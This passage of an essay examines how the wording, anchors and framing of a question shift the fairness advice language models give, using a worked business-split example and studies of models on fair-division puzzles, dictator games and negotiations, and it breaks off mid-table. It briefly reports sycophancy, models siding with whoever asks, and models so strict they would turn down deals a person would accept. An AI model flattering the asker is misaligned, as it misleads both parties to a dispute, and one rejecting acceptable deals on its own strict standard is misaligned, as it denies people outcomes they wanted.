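# Framing sensitivity of AI fairness advice and strategic adviser shopping

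## Fair splits, competing standards and AI advisers

People who have to divide something between them, such as partners closing a business or a couple separating, can ask an AI system what a fair split would be. Often the system is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. Its answer should depend on the facts that bear on fairness, but it may also change when those facts stay the same and only the presentation differs, such as the wording of the question, a number someone happens to mention, or the party the model is told it serves. This is called framing sensitivity. A party who notices it can try to profit by steering, which means wording, selecting or ordering what one adviser is told to get a favourable answer. They can also try adviser shopping, which means asking several advisers, or one adviser several times, and using only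 the most favourable answer.

Separating couples in Australia can already get official AI advice on dividing their property. amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property* describes an online service that suggests percentages, such as 55 to 45, based on the couple's circumstances and what a court would consider in a case like theirs. The couple can accept the suggestion or use it as a starting point. AAP's *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce* reports that the service opened in June 2020 with federal government funding.

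### Ana and Ben

Economists call the situation these couples face a bargaining problem. The parties have a total to divide. If they reach no agreement, each gets a fallback payoff, and this pair of payoffs is called the disagreement point. The surplus is the total minus those two payoffs. When it is positive, both parties can gain from a deal, but they want different deals. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to define a bargaining problem as a game with several stable, efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

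Suppose Ana and Ben have run a small venture together and now have $120,000 to divide. Ana put in $60,000 and 500 hours of work, and Ben put in $20,000 and 1,500 hours. If they cannot agree, Ana gets $50,000, Ben gets $30,000, and the remaining $40,000, called the surplus, is lost. Any division that gives Ana between $50,000 and $90,000 leaves both at least as well off as no deal.

They need a fairness standard, a rule for deciding which division is fair, to pick a point in that range. At least five standards have some merit.

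| Fairness standard | Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's gain over no deal | Ben's gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $60,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| In proportion to capital | $90,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| In proportion to hours | $30,000 | $90,000 | −$20,000 | $60,000 |
| Capital returned, rest halved | $80,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Surplus halved | $70,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

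Ana's fair share thus ranges from $30,000 to $90,000, even though nobody disputes the facts. The hours standard leaves her $20,000 worse off than no deal, so she will refuse it whatever its moral merits. The capital standard is almost as unlikely to be accepted, since Ben gains nothing by agreeing to it.

That does not refute the hours standard as a view about fairness. Ben can reply that Ana's better fallback gives her bargaining power, which is no reason she deserves more. Halving the surplus takes the fallback payoffs into account, while equal shares ignores them. Whether a strong fallback should earn someone a larger share is a real disagreement between the standards, and further calculation will not settle it.

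Bargaining theory has standards of its own. Stastny and colleagues list four:

- The Nash rule maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could have gained.
- The egalitarian rule makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible.
- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the payoffs.

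If a dollar is worth the same to Ana as to Ben, the first three rules all give her $70,000. For the Nash rule, if *a* is Ana's share in thousands of dollars, the product is (*a* − 50) × (90 − *a*), which peaks at *a* = 70, where each gains $20,000. The utilitarian rule doesn't favour any division, because every division adds up to $120,000. Someone who thinks contributions matter has no reason to be swayed by the agreement on $70,000, because none of the four rules takes account of who put in the money or the hours, except so far as these alter the payoffs.

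*The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 96 students at a Norwegian business school each received 300 kroner to invest. Chance decided whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. The students then met in anonymous pairs, and each proposed a division of their joint earnings. The design distinguishes three views of fairness. A strict egalitarian halves the total. A libertarian lets each person keep what their own investment produced, including any gain from a lucky rate of return. A liberal egalitarian divides the total in proportion to the sums invested, because people chose those but not their rate of return. The estimated shares were 43.5% strict egalitarian, 38.1% liberal egalitarian and 18.4% libertarian.

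The researchers had to estimate these figures with a statistical model of the students' offers, because 75 of the 96 students favoured themselves by offering less than any of the three ideals would require. Still, the model fitted much worse when the researchers dropped any one of the ideals. And these were a rather uniform group of first-year students facing a very simple case.

### Envy-free, proportional and maximin division

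Much of the research on language models and fairness borrows terms from fair division, a separate branch of theory about dividing goods that people value differently. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another's share to their own. A division among *n* people is proportional if each person values their share at 1/*n* of the total or more. A maximin division makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

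These standards can conflict even in small cases. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, give an example with two people and three indivisible goods. If we call the people Cara and Dev, and the goods a van, an oven and a fridge, Cara values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Dev values them at 35, 40 and 25, so each values all three together at 100.

If Cara gets the van and Dev gets the fridge and the oven, her payoff is 45 and his is 65. This is the maximin division, because no other allocation raises the lower payoff above 45. But Cara envies Dev, whose bundle she values at 55, and her 45 is less than half of what she thinks all three goods are worth. No allocation of all three goods is envy-free or proportional. Cara and Dev can remove the envy by leaving the fridge with nobody. Cara then takes the van (45), Dev takes the oven (40), and neither would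 swap, but this wastes a fridge that both of them wanted. They can also get equal payoffs of 35 each if Cara takes the fridge, Dev takes the van and the oven goes to waste.

A person's maximin share is distinct from the terms above. It is the most that person could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into as many piles as there are people and then receiving the worst pile. Cara's is 45 (the van in one pile, the oven and fridge in the other), so the maximin division above gives her at least that much, although she envies Dev. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximin share as one of several weaker guarantees for cases like this one, where no exactly fair allocation of indivisible goods exists.

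Only part of this carries over to Ana and Ben, because they are dividing money, which both value alike. All three standards require equal shares of the $120,000, since any other split leaves one person envious, with less than half and worse off than necessary. If maximin is applied to the gains over no deal instead, Ana gets $70,000. None of these calculations includes Ana's capital or Ben's hours. Han and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own tests leave out need, merit and prior disadvantage. Experiments on fair-division puzzles can therefore show whether a model's standard changes with the question, but they provide little evidence of how a model weighs Ana's money against Ben's time.

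### Facts, framing and advocacy

With so many defensible answers about, it is no criticism of an adviser that its answer changes. What matters is why it changes.

An adviser should change its recommendation when relevant facts change. If we learned that Ben would get $45,000 without a deal, not $30,000, the surplus would shrink to $25,000, and splitting it equally would give Ana $62,500 instead of $70,000. If we learned that Ben had already been paid a wage for his 1,500 hours, most people who cared about those hours would give them less weight. Stability is therefore not enough, because an adviser that always recommended equal shares would be perfectly stable but useless to anyone who thinks contributions count.

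Now suppose that the question states Ben's contribution before Ana's, or that it says Ana supplied three quarters of the capital where an earlier version said Ben supplied one quarter. Neither change is relevant to any fairness standard. If the recommended share still moves by $10,000, framing caused the change.

The line between the two is not always clear, because the standards disagree about which facts matter. Someone who favours equal shares would ignore the hours each person worked, while someone who divides by hours would ignore the capital each person put in. A workable rule is to treat a fact as relevant if any reasonable standard uses it, and to include every such fact in each version of the question.

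It can also be unclear whether a change in the question is only a change in wording. Han and colleagues asked models to judge shares of an imaginary pirate treasure. They argue that asking whether a share is acceptable and asking whether one would swap it for another are different decision problems. They may be right, but if Ana asks whether $70,000 is acceptable and Ben asks whether he should want to trade places with her, they are still in the same dispute, and they may get answers that rest on different standards without either of them knowing it.

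Advocacy is a different job from judging what is fair. Ana can legitimately ask an adviser for the best case for $90,000, and the adviser can honestly argue that she put in three quarters of the capital and that dividing by capital is a recognised standard. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which imagines near-term AI tools for reaching agreements, assigns the two jobs to different systems. A delegate tries to get a good result for the one party it works for, while a mediator, run by a trusted third party, hears both sides and looks for terms that both will think well of.

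A problem arises when Ana shows Ben the delegate's work as though it came from a mediator. Ben expects an advocate's brief to leave things out, so he discounts it. He gives a neutral judgment more weight because he assumes the same adviser would have named the same figure if he had asked. If that assumption is false, he has been misled, even if every sentence in the advice is true. Advocacy is therefore acceptable only when it is openly presented as advocacy.

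### How disagreement about fairness can sink a deal

This may seem to matter little in practice, since two sensible people would presumably not give up a $40,000 gain over a disagreement about moral philosophy.

Stastny and colleagues argue that they might, and that AI systems negotiating for people might too. Their simplest example is a game in which two players each choose B or S. If the choices differ, both get nothing. If both choose B, the players get 4 and 1; if both choose S, they get 2 each. The utilitarian rule favours B because the total payoff is 5 rather than 4. The egalitarian rule favours S because the worse-off player gets 2 rather than 1. The Nash rule favours choosing between B and S by tossing a fair coin that both players can see, which yields average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and the highest product of the two.

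The researchers then trained simple software agents separately, each to follow one such principle, and paired them up. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had not trained together typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, cooperation fell slightly between agents trained on the same principle and sharply between agents trained on different ones. Neither player gains from a mismatch in the B-or-S game, so greed does not explain the failures there. In a more complicated game, where agents collect coins on a grid, an agent sometimes classified a partner's principled play as cheating and punished it.

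Stastny and colleagues partly remedied this by building agents that accept a set of principles and switch when they detect that their partner is following a different one. In the B-or-S game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their two sets had no principle in common. But when an agent that will follow either of two principles is paired with one that will follow only one, the flexible agent always ends up following the inflexible agent's principle. So each side has a reason to be flexible, to avoid a breakdown, but also a reason to look rigid, so that the other side gives way.

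The experiments used small programs in toy games, and each program had exact information about what the other stood to gain. The results establish that the mechanism exists, but not how often it causes negotiations between people to fail.

The closest evidence on people comes from Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*. They paired 90 students in Vienna and gave them a general-knowledge quiz. The better scorer in each pair earned a claim to 1,660 points and the other a claim to 830. In nearly every case, the pot then shrank to 2,050 points, too little to cover both claims. The pair had 15 minutes to agree on a division or earn nothing from the bargaining. Before bargaining, each student said privately what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair.

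In 23 of the 45 pairs, the two answers were incompatible because they added up to more than the pot. When those pairs reached agreement, they took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for pairs with compatible answers. Pairs whose judgments were further apart made smaller and later concessions. The evidence on failed negotiations is weaker, since they were only indirectly linked to incompatible judgments. The researchers also observed the incompatibility rather than imposing it, so other differences between the pairs may have contributed.

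A party's role affects its view of what is fair, but some judgments are hard to explain as people simply picking whichever standard pays them most. The losers of the Vienna quiz thought, on average, that a fair division would give 61.6% to the other person. The winners' average for the same share was only a little higher, at 64.0%.

Ana and Ben can fail in this way. If Ana insists on dividing the money by capital and Ben insists on dividing it by hours, each claims $90,000, for a total of $180,000 from a pot of $120,000. More moderate claims can still conflict. Ana might ask only for her capital back and half the rest, which is $80,000, and Ben only for equal shares, which would give him $60,000. They are still $20,000 apart, each with a sincere and respectable argument, and $40,000 is at stake.

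### What an AI adviser would have to do

People have good reason to hand such a dispute to an outside adviser, since almost any figure between $50,000 and $90,000 is better for both parties than a breakdown. The adviser only has to give an answer that both will accept, even if it hasn't discovered the one true standard. Human arbitrators have long done this work, but they cost money and take time. Forethought suggests that cheap, quick AI adjudicators could make possible many deals that the risk of an expensive dispute now rules out. Stastny and colleagues raise the related possibility that artificial agents might deliberate together about which principles to use.

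Forethought acknowledges that the full version of AI arbitration would need a level of fairness and neutrality that nobody can achieve today. It also considers sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, an unsolved problem.

This hope can be fulfilled only if two conditions hold. First, the same facts must lead to the same recommended division, however someone words or orders them. Second, the recommended division must not depend on who asks. If the advice gives Ana $70,000 when she asks, it must give Ben $50,000 when he asks about the same facts.

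If reframing the question changes the advice, the parties will argue over wording instead of which standard to apply, and the better drafter will win. If the advice depends on who asks, the adviser may make the dispute worse. This is a real concern because language models tend to side with the asker. Suppose the adviser recommends $80,000 for Ana when she asks and $70,000 for Ben when he does. The two recommendations exceed the available money by $30,000, and each party now has a seemingly impartial opinion that supports holding out.

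The Australian service amica shows how easily the second issue can arise. In the ordinary version, the former partners must agree on statements about their assets and contributions. In the single-sided version, according to the South Australian Law Handbook, one person enters their own finances and an estimate of the former partner's, and receives a suggested division. The Legal Services Commission of South Australia reports that more than 5,000 people have obtained a suggestion this way without inviting the other party. Nothing suggests that they abused it, and someone may have good reason to want a private estimate first. But two former partners who each did this could easily get different answers because each had guessed at the other's finances.

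An adviser could meet both conditions and still give bad advice. One that always divided by hours would meet them, but it would recommend that Ana take $20,000 less than she gets by walking away. Han and colleagues warn of a similar problem with strict models. Most of the models they tested accepted shares that met only the weaker guarantees far less often than people did, so such a model, negotiating for someone, could turn down deals that person would have been content to take.

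## How the question asked changes which fairness standard a model applies

A share can pass one fairness standard and fail another. Someone who gets 31% of a treasure divided among four people has more than a quarter, so the share is proportional, but they may still envy a companion who got 35%. An adviser asked whether that share is fair could defend either answer, and the wording of the question may affect which standard the adviser applies.

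Han and colleagues tested this with their pirate puzzles. Four pirates divide ten items, and the respondent plays one of the pirates. In one puzzle the whole treasure is worth $236 to the respondent, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. The researchers already had answers from 150 people who had each judged ten such allocations. For each person, they ran each model once on the same ten puzzles in the same order, keeping its earlier answers in context. This produced about 1,500 answers per model to compare with the 1,500 from people.

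Each person, and the matching run, belonged to one of five treatments.

| Treatment | Bundles shown | Valuations shown | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own only | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | Everyone's | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Everyone's | Own | Keep or swap? |
| 4 | Everyone's | Own and others' | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Everyone's | Own and others' | Keep or swap? |

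The researchers counted a refusal to swap as a judgment that the share was fair.

### "Is your share acceptable?" and "keep or swap?"

The models included Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft; DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before answering; and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of them. This is how often each judged its share fair under the two questions.

| Respondent | Acceptable? | Keep or swap? |
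|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

The human answers shifted by 42 percentage points, more than any model's, so the effect is not unique to AI models. The answers from GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and the small differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free share, just under half of the proportional ones, and almost none that met only a weaker guarantee, so it came close to applying one strict test whichever question it got.

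The model's answers changed more with the information in the prompt. For comparable shares, its acceptance rate fell from 33% to 19% when the prompt revealed how the other pirates had divided the rest, presumably because it could then find a bundle worth more than its own. With the same information, people's acceptance rate rose slightly, from 80% to 86%, and Phi-4's rose much more, from 36% to 69%.

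DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, because it kept its share more often than it called its share acceptable. The reversal comes from the treatment that showed the other pirates' valuations, where DeepSeek-R1 took only 35% of the swaps that would have helped it at another pirate's expense, while people took 72% and GPT-5.6-Terra took 99%. It often kept a bundle when it valued another one more highly, so its refusals to swap are weak evidence that it judged its share fair.

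### What the models' written reasoning adds

Han and colleagues used a four-step procedure to find out which fairness standard the answers were based on. They analysed the written reasoning of Phi-4, DeepSeek-70B and DeepSeek-R1, but not that of GPT-5.6-Terra.

1. They collected all 4,500 responses from the three models, with the reasoning that preceded each answer.
2. They gave each response to another model, GPT-OSS-120B, along with the original puzzle, the treatment, the standard that the allocation satisfied, and formal definitions of the standards.
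3. GPT-OSS-120B labelled the main criterion behind the decision. It had ten labels to choose from: seven formal categories, including proportionality and envy-freeness, plus "own payoff only", "equal split" and "none".
4. They repeated the labelling with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The two judges agreed on 77.5% of the responses.

The labels depended more on the question than on the allocation. When the models saw only their own bundle, 75–100% of responses checked proportionality, as expected, since they had no other bundle to compare. When the models saw every bundle and had to say whether their share was acceptable, 28–47% of responses checked proportionality if the models knew only their own valuations, and 56–95% checked envy if they also knew the others' valuations. When the models had to keep or swap their bundle, 65–97% of responses considered only the model's own payoff.

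The exception was envy-free allocations, where the models reasoned about envy whichever question they were asked. An envy-free share is also the bundle its holder values most among those on offer, so self-interest and fairness lead to the same choice and the question asked makes little difference.

The switch from proportionality to envy in the acceptability question is puzzling because neither test uses the other pirates' valuations. The sample prompts suggest that part of the switch may reflect which test was easier to apply. The prompt with private valuations states what the whole treasure is worth to the respondent, but the prompt with everyone's valuations does not. A model given the second prompt can still find that total by adding up the values of the four bundles, but it can check for envy without adding anything.

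For other reasons too, the analysis is better evidence of a broad pattern than of why a model gave any one answer. The judge was told which standard each allocation satisfied, and the researchers found that the second judge sometimes just repeated that standard instead of reading the response. DeepSeek-R1 also graded its own reasoning. And written reasoning may not predict behaviour well. Most of DeepSeek-R1's keep-or-swap responses were labelled "own payoff only", yet it turned down most of the swaps that would have raised its payoff and lowered someone else's. Perhaps it assumed that the other pirate would have to agree.

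### A different wording or a different question?

Han and colleagues hold that the two questions pose different decisions, so they do not regard the gap between the answers as mere sensitivity to phrasing. They also note that other changes to the prompts mattered little. Replacing the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure with prizes or disaster supplies, did not uniformly raise or lower acceptance. Neither did telling some models that they were generous and others that they were selfish.

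In the main comparison, the drop from 63% to 26% does not show that Phi-4 contradicted itself. A person can be content with their salary and still take a better-paid job. The keep-or-swap question doesn't mention fairness, so a self-interested answer to it is reasonable.

"No uniform effect" still allows large effects in particular cases, though, so the evidence of stability is weaker than it sounds. When Phi-4 saw only its own bundle, it accepted every proportional share of pirate treasure, but only 27% of proportional shares when the scenario was changed to refugees dividing relief supplies. Gemini 2.5 Pro normally accepted every share worth at least half the total. When told that it was a generous person, it accepted only 37% of those shares and began accepting some smaller ones that it had always refused. A generous person arguably should answer that way. The refugee result is harder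 to defend, unless a refugee's need makes just a quarter of the supplies inadequate.

Smaller changes of wording also mattered. Models accepted fewer shares when the question said "fair" instead of "acceptable", though this change affected the advanced reasoning models less. Models also accepted fewer when the question asked about the "allocation" instead of the "share". Again, this is partly defensible, because "fair" is a more demanding word and "allocation" covers everyone's bundles. But few users would expect the choice between these words to matter.

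The criticism that models are sensitive to framing is therefore valid only to a limited extent, but it still matters for negotiation. A person who asks a model about fairness may get an answer based on a standard they did not choose and do not know about. Han and colleagues recommend that designers make a model report the standard it used along with its recommendation.

Switching between proportionality and envy-freeness would make no difference for Ana and Ben, since both standards split their cash equally. The results do not test whether the question asked could also steer a model between dividing by capital, by hours or by fallback payoffs, but they give some reason to suspect it.

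### Proposing a division and picking one from a menu

An adviser can also propose its own division or choose among several that someone else drew up. Hosseini and Khanna compared these tasks using four models from 2024 and ten small puzzles that earlier researchers had given to people. They gave each model each puzzle 100 times.

When the models had to propose the fairest division themselves, they often proposed an envy-free one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 51% of the time and GPT-4o 41%, compared with 44% for people. The models seldom proposed a division with equal outcomes, in which the recipients value their own shares as equally as the goods allow. Only about 8% of either model's proposals met this standard, compared with 31% of people's.

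GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose equality far more often when the researchers offered a menu of four or five divisions. In one puzzle, GPT-4o had proposed the perfectly equal division once in 100 attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never proposed it, but each picked it more than 80% of the time when it appeared on a menu. The other two models rarely chose equal outcomes, Gemini 1.5 Pro in fewer than 2% of its answers and Llama 3 in fewer than 1%.

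GPT-4o and Claude may have chosen equal divisions more often than they proposed them because such divisions are hard to find, not because their view of fairness changed. Their explanations show that, when proposing, they tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly. This often produces an envy-free division but rarely an equal one, which may be a single combination among many. Choosing from a menu requires no such search, and both models then seem to have favored equality. Offered five deliberately unequal divisions of one puzzle, GPT-4o picked the least unequal 89% of the time and Claude 73%, while Gemini picked the most unequal 93% of the time. Later models are much better at searching, so the gap between proposing and choosing may have narrowed.

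Answer format also matters in other economic tasks. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced open answers with multiple choice in a set of games, including several about dividing money. This significantly changed all four models' answers in about half of the games.

When Hosseini and Khanna added explanations of the fairness standards that each division met, the most common choice also changed for every model in several puzzles. They suspect that words such as "maximin" and "equitable" contributed to the change. Whoever writes the menu can therefore influence the answer both by choosing the options and by describing them.

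### What the word "fair" does

Hosseini and Khanna replaced the request for a fair division with a request for one that was "acceptable by all" or "most desirable", or simply for an allocation. The models then shifted towards whichever division produced the highest total value, even if one person got most of it.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that three 2024 models tended to favour high total value even when asked to be fair. They tested the models on thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and fifteen goods. They measured fairness by a relaxed form of envy-freeness, which requires any envy to disappear if one item is removed from the envied bundle. A division that fully meets this condition scores 100%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 35% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 17%, while all three achieved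 more than 90% of the highest possible total value. An ordinary algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's payoffs scored 100% for fairness and still achieved 86% of the highest possible total value.

The two studies used different problems, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the other study's envy-free proposals. Cookson and colleagues found far more balanced divisions when there were only as many goods as people, which is closer to the small puzzles that Hosseini and Khanna used. Cookson and colleagues also told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. Giving each item to whoever values it most is about the easiest method under that restriction, so the scores may partly reflect the models' limits rather than their idea of fairness.

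The more useful result is about how to get a model to apply a chosen standard. Cookson and colleagues tried three versions of the task. The first asked for a fair division without defining fairness. The second defined the relaxed envy condition and called it a fairness criterion. The third stated the same condition as a mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or goods to be shared.

Defining the condition raised the fairness scores, but they still fell as the researchers made fairness and total value harder to combine. With only the mathematical version, the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini held steady, while Claude continued to favour total value. The researchers conclude that the best way to get a particular standard is to state it as a mathematical goal without the word "fair", because that word lets the model mix in its own ideas.

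Background details mattered much less. Whether the problem described objects for people, heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference. Each description was only a line long, though, and a more detailed one might have a larger effect.

### Changes that should make no difference

Some changes to a prompt leave the question the same but still change the model's answer. When Hosseini and Khanna shuffled the order in which one puzzle listed the people, the division that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proposed most often became 73 percentage points less common. Reordering the people barely changed how often GPT-4o gave its usual answer, but reordering the goods in that puzzle made the answer 23 points more common. The researchers also tested asking for the answer in a fixed data format from the start, instead of letting the model reply freely and then convert its reply. This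 changed the most common division in three of ten puzzles for GPT-4o and in seven of ten for Claude.

The dictator game is closer to Ana and Ben's problem because it involves dividing money. One player decides how to split a sum with another, who has no say. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight models ten neutral rewordings of the game and repeated each ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's first message.

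Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people in such games give away about 28% on average. The DeepSeek and Claude models stayed very close to half. Gemini, Grok and, to some extent, Mixtral were erratic, and Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Some of this variation is ordinary randomness between repeated runs, which the researchers' settings allowed. But no theory of fairness would justify giving different amounts because of which name is used for the same currency.

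Longer system prompts had clearer effects. The one from DeepSeek's product made several models more generous, including models from other companies. Users don't normally see these instructions, so two people could ask the same question in the same words and get different advice because they used different apps. Neither player in the games had contributed anything, so equal division was the obvious answer, though several models departed from it. For the same reason, the games cannot show whether wording would shift a model between dividing by capital and dividing by hours.

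The largest effect comes from a life-or-death vote, not a task about dividing money. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave the vote to 82 models. Anyone who picks option A survives, and anyone who picks option B survives only if enough others pick it too. One version of the prompt opens with the guarantee that A is safe. The other describes what happens if a majority picks each option, including that everyone survives if most people pick B. The rules are the same except in an exact tie, which the second version does not cover. The models picked B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

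The effect was smaller in the trials where models reasoned visibly before answering. B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% in those trials and from 5.4% to 81.1% in the others. This was not a controlled comparison, so the models in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study shows how far a logically equivalent wording can move an answer, but it does not estimate how far such a wording would move a recommended share.

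### Wordings that would favour Ana or Ben

None of these experiments included two people who had put in different amounts of money and work, so what follows is a prediction based on the experiments and on the arithmetic of the standards. Suppose that only the last sentence of the question changes, and that every version gives the same full set of facts: the $120,000, the capital, the hours and what each person gets without a deal.

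| Last sentence of the question | Standard it suggests | Ana gets | Who would prefer this wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What split would leave neither of us wanting to trade places?" | Equal shares | $60,000 | Ben |
| "How should we reward the work each of us did?" | In proportion to hours | $30,000 | Ben, though Ana would refuse the result |
| "How should we share what we gain by reaching a deal?" | Surplus halved | $70,000 | Ana, if the alternative is equal shares |
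| "How do we each get our money back and share the profit?" | Capital returned, rest halved | $80,000 | Ana |
| "What return should each of us get on the money we put in?" | In proportion to capital | $90,000 | Ana, though Ben would gain nothing |

Most of these sentences make their fairness standard almost explicit. If Ben saw the question about getting one's money back, he could object that it ignores his extra thousand hours. He is more likely to be misled if Ana shows him only the answer, because he can't see how the question was framed.

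Other wordings are harder to spot. Suppose Ana proposes $70,000 for herself and $50,000 for Ben. She could ask whether $50,000 is an acceptable share for someone who would otherwise get $30,000. Ben could ask whether someone in his position should want to trade places with Ana. A lenient model might answer yes to both, which would let Ana call the proposal acceptable and Ben call it unfair. A model as strict as GPT-5.6-Terra might reject Ben's share under either question because it is less than half, which would favor Ben.

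Ana and Ben could also influence the advice by choosing what a menu of options lists. If it lists each person's total, the option that looks equal is $60,000 each, which is better for Ben. If it lists each person's gain compared with no deal, the option that looks equal is a gain of $20,000 each, which gives Ana $70,000. Both menus would be accurate, and a model that picks equal outcomes from menus, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, could recommend either split.

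The advice from Cookson and colleagues suggests that writing the rule as arithmetic would help. "Give each person their no-deal payoff plus half of what remains" yields $70,000 for Ana and contains no word like "fair" to replace with a synonym. Ana and Ben would still have to agree on that rule first, and Ben has an obvious reason to propose a different one.

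## Anchors, defaults and reference points

Ana and Ben might agree on neutral wording for their question but still disagree about which numbers to include. A number can sway the advice in three ways.

- An anchor is a number mentioned before a judgment that pulls the judgment towards it. Ana might remark that the venture once considered buying a van for $85,000.
- A default is an option that someone has already filled in. Ana might upload a form that reads "Ana's share: $80,000", with a note that the adviser can change it.
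- A reference point is the starting position from which people count gains and losses. Ana might point out that last year, when she and Ben expected the venture to be worth $160,000, they agreed that she would get $100,000 of it and Ben $60,000.

An adviser should ignore the price of the van because it has no bearing on fairness. The agreement is arguably relevant, so ignoring it could be a mistake. How much weight the form deserves depends on who filled it in and why.

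### How to measure an anchor's pull

The anchoring index compares the answers people or models give after seeing a high anchor with those they give after seeing a low one:

anchoring index = (median answer with the high anchor − median answer with the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose we ask an adviser about Ana's share 50 times while mentioning a van that cost $85,000, and 50 times while mentioning one that cost $55,000. In this invented example, the median recommendations are $73,000 and $67,000. The index is 6,000 ÷ 30,000, or 0.2, so each extra $10,000 in the van's price moves $2,000 from Ben to Ana. An index of 0 would mean that the van's price made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the recommendation rose dollar for dollar with the price.

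The index does not show which of the two anchors had the effect, so a careful tester also asks the question without mentioning a van. The difference between the medians must also exceed the noise floor, which is how much the model's answers vary when exactly the same question is repeated.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used the best-known human anchoring result as a benchmark. In that study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people an unrelated number, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen the number 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Dividing the difference between the medians by the difference between the anchors gives an index of 0.36.

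Valencia-Clavijo put similar questions to six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. Rather than collect answers, Valencia-Clavijo recorded the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100% and used these probabilities to calculate the model's average answer. This can reveal an effect that is hard to see in individual answers. If an anchor raises the chance of a high answer from one in ten to three in ten, most single answers will look the same as before.

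The models' average estimates mostly rose with the anchor. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the six models was about 7 percentage points, an anchoring index of 0.13 (the shift divided by the gap between the anchors). The comparison with people is loose because the human figure comes from a single question. The results also come from models that nobody would consult about a business today. A higher average does not show whether a model's estimates shifted generally or the model just repeated the anchor more often.

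Valencia-Clavijo also divided each prompt into four parts, one of them the anchor, and removed the parts in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor added, on average, to the log-probabilities of the answers. These contributions often did not match the shifts in the estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, a higher anchor usually raised the estimate while the anchor's measured contribution fell. Measuring how much a number contributes therefore cannot replace changing the number and comparing the answers.

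### Opening offers

The most obvious anchor in a negotiation is the opening offer. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from an online marketplace. They compared ordinary negotiations with ones where they instructed the seller to open above its target price, and with ones where the buyer also knew the seller would do this.

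The researchers scored each deal from the buyer's side, with 1 for paying the buyer's own target price and 0 for paying the most it should accept. On this scale, a loss of 0.1 equals 7% of the gap between the two sides' target prices. The table shows how much each buyer lost when the seller opened high. The two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, write out their working at length before they reply.

| Buyer | Loss if not told of the tactic | Loss if told |
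|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less susceptible to anchoring. The results for QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, support this. But o1 lost as much as GPT-4o unless it had information about the tactic, so the ability to reason at length was not enough alone to protect it.

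The buyers' reported satisfaction was a poor measure of what they had lost. In 32 of the 50 negotiations between GPT-4o agents that the researchers examined closely, the buyer reported more satisfaction when the seller had opened with a high price, despite the higher final prices. The buyer may have counted the seller's larger price reductions as a success.

The instructions may also have changed more than the seller's opening price. In one negotiation over a flat, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. With the tactic, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening price rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300, an index of 1.5, because the seller conceded $300 instead of $400. This is only one example and could be chance.

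A cleaner test changes only the opening price. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, ran one in AgoraBench, their collection of simulated markets. The seller of a camera opened at $550 or $520, and in a third version the buyer made the first offer. The table gives the average prices and an index calculated from averages instead of medians.

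| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Index | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
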